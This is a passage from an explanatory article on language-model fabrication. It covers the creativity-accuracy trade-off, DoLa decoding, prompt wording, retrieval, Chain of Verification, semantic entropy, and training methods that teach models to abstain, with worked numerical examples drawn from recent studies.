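| Llama 8B, coding | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | as low as −5% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B, coding | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | −0.5% to +1.5% |
| Mistral 7B, coding | −3% to +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −2.5% to +2.5% |
| Llama 1B, stories | +5% to +8% | as low as −8% | not tested |
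| Llama 8B, stories | +5% to +8% | −3% to −2% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B, stories | about +2% | −3% to −2% | not tested |

Llama 70B changed little on the coding test, by at most 1% with DoLa and 3% with retrieval. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method.

These are relative changes, so a gain of 12.5% would raise a score of 20% to only 22.5%. The differences between methods are also less clear than the summary suggests. Retrieval lowered Llama 8B's coding score by more than DoLa lowered any model's. DoLa stands out because its effect was nearly always negative. Retrieval may have had little effect because it fetched programming tutorials, which were a poor match for puzzles told as stories.

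Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification helps because questioning a draft leads the model to consider other approaches. But they didn't test this, and a second draft might be more varied even without the questions. Comparing Chain of Verification with a plain request to rewrite would help show whether the questions make a difference.

### How DoLa works

A language model computes its predictions in a stack of layers. Normally only the last layer's output is converted into token probabilities, but an earlier layer's output can be converted the same way. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge tends to emerge in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last is more likely to be right.

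For each new token, DoLa does the following:

1. It computes probabilities from the last layer and from a set of earlier ones.
2. It picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.
3. It discards any token whose probability in the last layer is below a set fraction, here a tenth, of the likeliest token's.
4. It scores each remaining token x by log q_last(x) − log q_early(x), where q is the probability from each layer, and turns the scores back into probabilities.

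Suppose the model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and has these made-up probabilities:

| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Last ÷ earlier | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 16% |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 77% |
| Melbourne | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 6% |

"Sydney" is the most likely token in the last layer, but the probability of "Canberra" has grown by a larger factor since the earlier layer, so DoLa ranks it first. Without the third step, an absurd token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would rank above both.

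Banerjee and colleagues think that DoLa lowers divergent creativity because it subtracts out the early layers, which carry more exploratory ideas. They trained probes to predict from each layer whether a solution would be divergently creative, and the early layers predicted it best. When they boosted the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent creativity. Probes trained on Llama's output didn't work for Qwen-Coder, so each model needs its own.

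### What the creativity scores leave out

Banerjee and colleagues scored programs and stories for creativity but not for factual accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether the three methods reduced false statements, as other researchers designed them to do. A story has few facts to get wrong. Boosting the early layers might also undo any accuracy DoLa gains, but nobody tested this.

Their measures of divergent creativity are also weak. The coding score doesn't require the program to work, so a broken program with strange techniques can score highly. The story score, called DIST-N, multiplies the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct. For "the rain fell and the rain fell", these shares are 4/6, 4/5 and 4/4, which gives a score of 0.53. Any seven different words score a perfect 1, even in a meaningless order.

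A deliberate refrain therefore lowers a story's DIST-N score, while nonsense raises it. Longer stories also tend to repeat more phrases, so a method can raise the score just by making stories shorter. Nonsense would lower the coherence score, but neither score measures whether the plot is original.

A better test would score the same texts for both originality and factual accuracy. The experiment with vivid and accurate profiles could do this if the judges also rated each profile's originality. If the most original profiles had no more false claims than the least original, the case for a general trade-off would be much weaker.

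### Training a model to make associations

Training can also change how creative a model is. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames. In this game, one player gives a single-word clue linking several target words, and teammates try to pick those words from a larger set. For example, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". The game suits training because a program can score the guesses without anyone judging creativity.

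The reward is the share of target words guessed, minus the share of wrong words guessed, minus the share of guesses that aren't on the board. If the guesses include three of four targets and one of five wrong words, the reward is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55.

After training, the largest, 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts. But its score fell from 80% to 67% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 61% to 59% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its scores on two other mathematics tests hardly changed. Deshpande and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between diversity and precision, and warn against using their models where factual accuracy is critical.

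The evidence for a trade-off between creativity and accuracy is weak. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 13-point drop amounts to four problems. Precision here also means solving mathematics and science problems, which is different from recalling facts or declining to invent them.

The smallest model also doesn't fit a strict trade-off, in which creativity and precision add up to a fixed total. It improved on all four reasoning tests and on 14 of the 23 creativity measures, although the variety of words it produced on the unrelated-words test fell by half. But this model may have started well below its limit, in which case its gains would be weak evidence about whether the best models can improve on both.

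## Reducing fabrication when using a model: prompts, retrieval and checking

Users of a finished model can't retrain it, but they can choose what the prompt asks for, which documents it includes and how to check the answer. These choices address different causes of fabrication. Rewriting the prompt helps when its demands conflict, and retrieval helps when the model lacks a fact. Checking mainly helps when the model might give a different answer on another attempt.

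### Removing the conflict from the prompt

A prompt that asks for a vivid, detailed and strictly accurate profile of a little-known engineer doesn't specify which demand the model should relax if there aren't enough facts to meet them all. For drafting tasks such as slides and launch copy, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends telling the model which claims must come from sources and which parts it may write creatively. The suggested wording forbids invented names, figures and customer outcomes, and calls for placeholders or clearly labelled assumptions where there is little evidence.

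The same approach would turn the request for the profile into something like this:

> Write a lively profile of this engineer in up to 300 words. If vividness and accuracy conflict, put accuracy first. You may make up comparisons and one short scene in which a present-day traveller crosses her bridge. Begin the scene with "Imagined:". Do not make up dates, names, quotations or events in her life. If you don't know something that a profile would normally include, write "unknown". A shorter profile is fine.

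The new prompt ranks the two demands, limits invention to comparisons and one scene, requires the model to label that scene, and allows "I don't know" as an answer. It also drops the word "detailed" and replaces the target length with a maximum, so the model doesn't have to pad its answer.

The toy scores used earlier for this profile show why ranking the demands may not be enough. When the judge went by appearances, the honest reply beat the invented one only if accuracy had about 12 times the weight of each other demand. Dropping the demand for detail lowers the required weight to about 5 times. If the permitted scene also raises the honest reply's vividness from 0.5 to 0.8, accuracy needs only slightly more weight than vividness. Giving the model a harmless way to be vivid could therefore matter more than insisting on accuracy.

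This reasoning uses made-up numbers, and direct evidence is scarce. OpenAI's guide gives no measurements, and the survey by Do and colleagues found no paper showing that guidance on when to put accuracy before creativity improves results. Instruction order may also matter. GPT-4o was less likely to follow a constraint when a contradictory one came later in the prompt, so putting the accuracy rules near the end seems sensible.

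A more basic weakness of labels is that they miss false details to which the model gives a high probability. The model can label a scene it was told to make up, but it will state such a detail, like a wrong opening date, as fact. Rewriting the prompt removes a reason to invent details, but it doesn't make the model any better at telling which details are true.

### Permission to answer "unknown"

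Letting the model answer "unknown" is meant to reduce guessing, which accuracy scoring rewards. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* with 200 made-up bacteria. Some had names made of English words, such as "Amber Field", and others had Latin-looking names, such as *Solispira lumina*. The remaining names combined a real genus with an invented species name, or an invented genus with a real species name.

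They asked 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive. The prompt told the models to answer "NA" if the name wasn't a real species or if they had no information about it. In 33.6% of the 11,399 responses, the models claimed some knowledge anyway. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

Münch and colleagues count all these ratings as hallucinations, but claiming limited knowledge of a non-existent bacterium is milder than describing its shape or habitat. They didn't ask the models to describe the invented species, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have made up such details. The average also depends heavily on the choice of models, which included many small and old ones.

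To see whether the wording mattered, they tried three prompts on some of the models. The table shows how often the models claimed knowledge of an invented species:

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Larger models, such as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief definitions of each rating | 98% | 1.5% |
| Longer descriptions | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Numerical criteria | 74% | 0% |

The third prompt defined limited knowledge, for example, as fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. The paper is inconsistent about which prompts allowed "NA" as an answer. According to the results section, the second and third both did, but the methods section mentions this only for the third.

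If the results section is right, permission and longer descriptions together changed Llama's answer for only one name in 200, and the numerical criteria caused the rest of the fall to 74%. If the methods section is right, the permission, the criteria or both could have caused the fall. Either way, Llama still claimed to know most of the invented species after being told it didn't have to. The larger models rejected nearly all of them even with the first prompt, so the permission could make little difference to their results on this test.

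Inviting a model to say "I don't know" had a much larger effect on the two small models that Kim and colleagues tested. But the researchers counted a model as expressing doubt if it did so in just one of many versions of a question, so a user who asks once might not see that doubt.

Invented names may also be an easy test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on made-up artworks and research papers, and on real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline when the work didn't exist, and struggled more with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training text, which give the model a chance of guessing right. A developer who tests a prompt only on made-up people could overestimate how well it will work for little-known engineers.

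Models that are allowed to abstain also withhold some answers they would have gotten right. In the bacteria study, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as other models did. They may not have known some of the answers, but the species were relatively well documented.

A prompt can ask the model to rate its own knowledge alongside its answer, rather than withhold the answer. Münch and colleagues asked models for traits of real bacteria, such as whether they form spores, in a prompt that didn't allow "NA". Balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight however common it is, averaged 72.6% for species where the models rated their knowledge as limited, 76.2% where they rated it as moderate and 79.7% where they rated it as extensive.

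The ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but not reliable. Münch and colleagues also checked a sample of traits missing from their reference data, for species in the highest category, where the model's rating of its own knowledge was "extensive". Published research supported 21 of the 26 traits with a clear result, so about a fifth were wrong even in this category.

### How retrieval works

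A prompt that permits "unknown" still gives the user no date of birth. If the date is written down somewhere, retrieval can put it in front of the model. A typical system for searching a fixed collection works as follows:

1. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
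3. It puts those passages into the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
4. The model generates its answer one token at a time, as it would for any other prompt.

With web search, the model writes the search terms itself. It receives a list of results with short extracts, opens some of the pages, and can search again if they don't contain the answer. OpenAI's guide recommends another search when a required fact, date or source is missing, but not just to improve the phrasing.

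Retrieval reduces fabrication but does not prevent it, because the model still generates the answer. A retrieved passage with the right date makes that date much more likely to appear, but the model's weights still influence every token, and nothing forces the answer to match the passage.

Suppose search finds the right passage for 80% of questions, and the model reports it correctly 95% of the time. The system then answers 76% of questions correctly and misreports the passage in 4%. When the passage is missing, suppose the model invents an answer half the time and declines otherwise. That adds wrong answers to another 10% of questions, for a total of 14%. In this example, more than two thirds of the errors come from questions where search failed and the model answered anyway, so retrieval works much better with a model that abstains when the passage is missing.

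### What retrieval removes

Search works very well for short questions whose answers are on the web. Fan and colleagues cite a result of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Without search, GPT-5 got about half of those questions right in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, though the settings may have differed. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so scores on that test can't rise much further.

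Retrieval can also make up for a smaller model. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 150 urology questions. A system gave better answers with retrieval than without it in 88.5% of cases. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also outperformed one with 70 billion when only the smaller model used retrieval. When the researchers asked about an invented disease, "Aadhises", the system declined to answer.

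An answer can improve without containing fewer fabrications, and a single example involving an invented disease is only anecdotal evidence. Heydari and Alavi searched four databases for research on hallucination in medicine and medical education, and only five of the 21 sources they kept were empirical studies.

HalluHard is a harder test, because its questions need long answers with a citation for each factual claim. A language model picks claims from the answers, opens the cited sources and judges each claim. For a claim to pass, the source must exist as described and must support the claim. (For programming, the judge looks instead for invented software packages and functions, and marks the whole response.) Two models took the test with and without web search, and the table shows their hallucination rates:

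| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search made a large difference in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus slightly worse in programming, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

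These hallucination rates include true claims that the cited source doesn't support. This partly explains why the rates without search are so high, since a model citing from memory can easily get a fact right and its source wrong. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched human labels about 88% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two human annotators. That check covered only about 120 claims, all from the research questions.

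### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the source was wrong and how often it failed to support the claim. Subtracting the first kind of failure from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't back them up:

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, unsupported claim |
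|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers. But GPT-5.2 attached unsupported claims to real sources almost as often as before, and Opus still did so for more than a fifth of its claims.

One answer in the test cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA, with the correct details, to support the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Errors like this are harder to catch than invented court cases. A lawyer can look up *Varghese* in a database and find nothing, but has to read a real decision to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

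Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to file formats. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results to check the details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing pages it could read in full. A user can avoid this failure by pasting a paper's text into the prompt.

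Poor documents cause a different kind of error. If a search for the engineer returns a page about someone else with the same name, a faithful summary will give the wrong woman's birthday. The documents may also contradict each other, be out of date or repeat something another model made up. HalluHard misses most of these errors because it tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the source is right.

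The documents may also lack the answer, and some of the models in Roig's tests made one up when that happened. Even with retrieval, the rewritten prompt would still need its "unknown" rule, ideally worded to cover anything the documents leave out.

### Chain of Verification

A model can also check its own draft without any documents. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, set out a method with four steps, each carried out by the same model:

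1. Draft an answer.
2. Write questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Revise the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model's draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates questions about where each of them was born, and answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. It revises the list, keeping Trump and dropping Clinton and Bloomberg.

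Asking a direct question about a claim works best when the model has the fact but the original request didn't bring it out. Hillary Clinton was a senator for New York, so her name is a likely continuation of a list of New York politicians. A direct question about her birthplace makes "Chicago" more likely.

The text in the prompt when the model answers the questions matters more than the order of the steps. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. A draft that lists Clinton as a New Yorker makes "New York" a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace. The two-step version answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version also gives each question its own prompt, so that the answers can't influence one another.

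Dhuliawala and colleagues compared these versions on 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city. The model was Llama 65B, which is now very old:

| Method | Right names per question | Wrong names per question | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

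Hiding the draft worked better than the joint version. Separating the questions from one another made no clear difference on such a small test. The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the right ones, and the final lists still had nearly two wrong names for every right one.

The method sometimes increases the number of correct answers a model gives. On 418 questions that each had several short answers, the factored version raised the share of the correct answers that the model found from 38% to 46%, and the share of its own answers that were correct from 40% to 50%.

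HalluHard suggests that newer models also repeat mistakes already in the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. A user who doubts a reference should therefore ask about it in a new conversation, without the earlier reply. Schwartz instead stayed in the conversation that had produced *Varghese* when he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real.

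Models that write out their reasoning may do some of this checking unprompted, but with the draft in view. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning off and between 25.7% and 33.5% with it on. More reasoning didn't steadily lower the rate, and for Opus 4.5 it made almost no difference.

Chain of Verification is slower and more expensive than a single call to the model. With ten checking questions, the factored version needs 13 calls, although the model can answer the ten questions in parallel. Banerjee and colleagues found that Chain of Verification raised divergent creativity in most of their tests, so it may still suit a vivid profile.

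The main weakness of self-verification is that the model checks its answers against its own weights. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the model may confirm a wrong answer in specialised fields such as engineering, and proposes adding retrieval. If search supplied the answers to the checking questions, the model could catch errors about facts it never learned, provided the documents were good.

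### Semantic entropy

When a model lacks a fact, a checking question may produce another guess. A different guess is still useful, because the disagreement shows that the model has no stable answer. The two-answer experiment was the simplest form of this comparison, and a more refined version measures how much a larger set of answers disagree.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published the best-known method of this kind in *Nature*. Their software asks the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1 and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. A language model makes these comparisons. The score is then

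SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. (The original version uses the model's probabilities for each answer instead of a simple count. Counting performs about as well, and works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.)

Suppose the question is when the engineer's bridge opened. Of ten answers, four give 1961, three give 1962, two give 1958 and one gives 1970. The four groups contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total entropy of 1.28 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If all ten answers agree, the only group has a share of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30 nats.

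Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Without it, ten sentences that all correctly give Paris as the answer could look like ten different answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and simple mathematics, using models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

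The score doesn't correct anything, so when it is high, the system still has to decline to answer, search for documents or ask a person. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the score as a safety gate for medical software, partly because it doesn't require retraining the model.

The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the software grouped them separately because the year doesn't imply the exact date. It therefore flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

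A biography needs an extra step, because ten biographies of one person will cover different parts of her life. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

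*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares each claim with 25 fresh replies to the original prompt instead of using questions. It sorts the replies by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy across those three groups. This is simpler, but it can miss invented details in vivid writing. If one profile invents a quarrel with a contractor and none of the other 25 mentions it, all 25 fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is 0, the same score as for a fact that every profile repeats.

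### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among sampled answers, so it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and designed the method only for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. A model may repeat an error because its training text contained a common misconception, or make the kind of confident error that *HACK* found even on facts stored in the model. The method can also miss a less consistent error by chance. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all contain that answer about 35% of the time.

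Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's most likely answer all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is close to chance or worse.

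This result follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample agrees, the entropy is 0, and no right answer can score lower. More worryingly, as the Qwen and Llama models grew, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

As a safety gate blocks more errors, a growing share of those left would therefore be ones it cannot detect. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, makes 30 unstable errors and repeats 10 others every time. A gate that blocks 25 of the unstable errors and 8 right answers cuts the error rate among the remaining answers from 40% to 22%. But 10 of the 15 remaining errors are repeated ones, and a stricter gate would mostly remove right answers.

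Much of the later work improves the measurement or reduces the computation it needs. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let an answer belong partly to several groups instead of wholly to one, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" could largely overlap. They also use a form of entropy with an adjustable weight for rare answers, and report more stable results from small numbers of samples. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which aim to provide a similar signal with less computation than repeated sampling. Neither change helps detect an error that every sample shares.

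Asking a different model is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with a probe on the first model. This raised the detection score for self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 on a set of questions that the probes hadn't been trained on.

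Some of that improvement probably comes from using a second model with more knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers and Qwen2.5-72B checked them, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activity. Much smaller second models also helped, but by less. The probes need labelled examples and access to internal activity, which users of commercial models don't have. These users can still ask another company's model the same question without showing it the first answer. Agreement between the two models is better evidence than ten matching answers from one, but both may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages.

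## Reducing fabrication in training

Unlike prompts, retrieval and checking, post-training changes a model's weights. It can make the model decline more often when it lacks a fact, but it can also make fabrication worse, depending on which examples the developer uses and how the developer scores replies.

### Examples that contain unfamiliar facts

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers written by people or other models. Some of those answers contain facts the model doesn't have. A model trained to answer "1961" about a bridge it has never come across may learn the date, but it may also learn to give a date whenever someone asks for one.

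In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts with different sample questions, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

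The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. The results fit a simple equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are known and half unknown, predicted accuracy is about 40.6% once the model has learned all the known ones, and it falls to 36.4% once the model has learned all the unknown ones too.

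Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set worked about as well. But training only on the facts the model knew best gave lower accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts it got right only some of the time (43.6%).

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models. The smallest model's accuracy on facts it had reliably known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained no new facts.

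Two methods limited the loss of accuracy. The first updates only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. The model kept its accuracy of 93% but learned only 1% of the new facts. The second is self-distillation. The developer saves a copy of the model after one round of training on familiar facts, then penalises the model in later rounds if its token probabilities drift too far from the copy's. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

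Both methods also helped when models were trained on 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under normal fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. However, normal fine-tuning left accuracy only 2.6 points below its level before training, so ordinary instruction data may do only modest harm.

### Forgetting and guessing

Kaplan and colleagues argue that training on new facts increases a model's errors because those facts interfere with similar ones it has already learned, not because the model learns to guess. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the codes. Both sets trained the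 model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, so a general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

This is good evidence that interference causes forgetting. It doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches a model to guess, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right. If fine-tuning also made a model stop saying "I don't know" in response to other questions, their measure wouldn't show it.

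Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did count abstentions. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from its weights alone:

| Training on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
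| right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| preferences between replies | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |

The model never declined a question after fine-tuning on correct answers or after training with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. Post-training can therefore teach a model to guess, as well as make it forget facts.

### Raters who can't check every claim

Developers also train models on people's rankings of replies. Suppose a rater compares "The bridge opened in 1961", which has a 30% chance of being right, with "I don't know". The rater checks a share c of such claims and prefers the date unless a check shows that it is wrong. The rater will prefer the date in 1 − 0.7c of the comparisons, and would have to check over 71% of the claims to prefer "I don't know" more than half the time. Invented details that make a reply more impressive would also raise its ranking unless a check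 showed that they were wrong.

The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and colleagues list human feedback among the methods that reduce hallucination, which makes sense if raters check claims and mark down the false ones.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama declined more questions after training on preferences, but it also gave fewer right answers. Qwen2.5-7B barely changed. These results give little support to the idea that training on preferences leads models to guess, though answers to short factual questions have little room for the confident, detailed prose that might sway a rater.

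### Training a model to decline

The most direct remedy is to include abstentions in the fine-tuning examples. Wei and colleagues did this as follows, adapting an earlier method called R-Tuning:

1. They sampled 256 answers from the model to each training question.
2. If none was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know".
3. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting mixture of answers and abstentions.

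Gekhman and colleagues had tried a similar approach on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. Their model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%. Training for longer also stopped reducing accuracy on the answered questions.

The method did less well in Wei and colleagues' tests. Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 33.5%, but its right answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. One possible reason is that 256 attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 92% of the time. The question then keeps its original answer, so the fine-tuning still teaches the model to guess.

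Abstention can also spread to unrelated tasks. After being trained to abstain on CRAG questions, the model declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The training used bare answers, which probably damaged the model's ability to do mathematics, so many of the problems it declined may have been ones it could no longer solve. Ordinary fine-tuning on bare answers to the same questions also cut the share solved, to 16.3%. A version trained on the model's own written reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", solved 79.5% and declined under 1%.

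### Scoring errors below abstentions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The arithmetic is the same as for test scores. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points when errors earn 0, but −0.4 when errors lose a point.

*TruthRL* uses this penalty. It samples several replies to the same question and compares each reply's score with the group's average. Suppose that three of ten replies are right, five are wrong and two abstain, and that a right reply scores 1. If errors and abstentions both score 0, the average is 0.3, so training makes abstaining less likely. If errors score −1 instead, the average is −0.2, so training makes abstaining more likely. If the model later gets five right and three wrong under the same penalty, the average is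 0.2, and training makes abstaining less likely. The method therefore adjusts as the model's knowledge changes, and nobody has to label in advance what the model knows.

This worked much better than fine-tuning on abstentions. Across the four question sets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. When the prompt included retrieved documents, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

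Without retrieval, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered 36.7% of the questions correctly. Using *TruthRL* instead would lower accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points but reduce wrong answers by about 43 points, which seems a good trade for most users.

The model also improved on the three question sets it hadn't trained on. On GSM8K, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and the model declined to answer only 2.7% of the problems.

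The reward for abstaining controls how cautious the model becomes. If right answers score 1, errors −1 and abstentions r, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with retrieval:

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if chance is above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
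| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by about one point. Raising it again to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones, which could still be worthwhile if errors do serious harm. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

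Fixed rewards can also make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) reports a problem called abstention collapse under rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training compared replies within groups, and most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores higher in such a group, so a model that trains on too many hard questions could learn to decline easy ones too.

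### Rewarding honest confidence

Declining also withholds information. Someone researching the bridge might prefer "possibly 1961, but I'm only 30% sure" to "I don't know". Damani and colleagues train a model to state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

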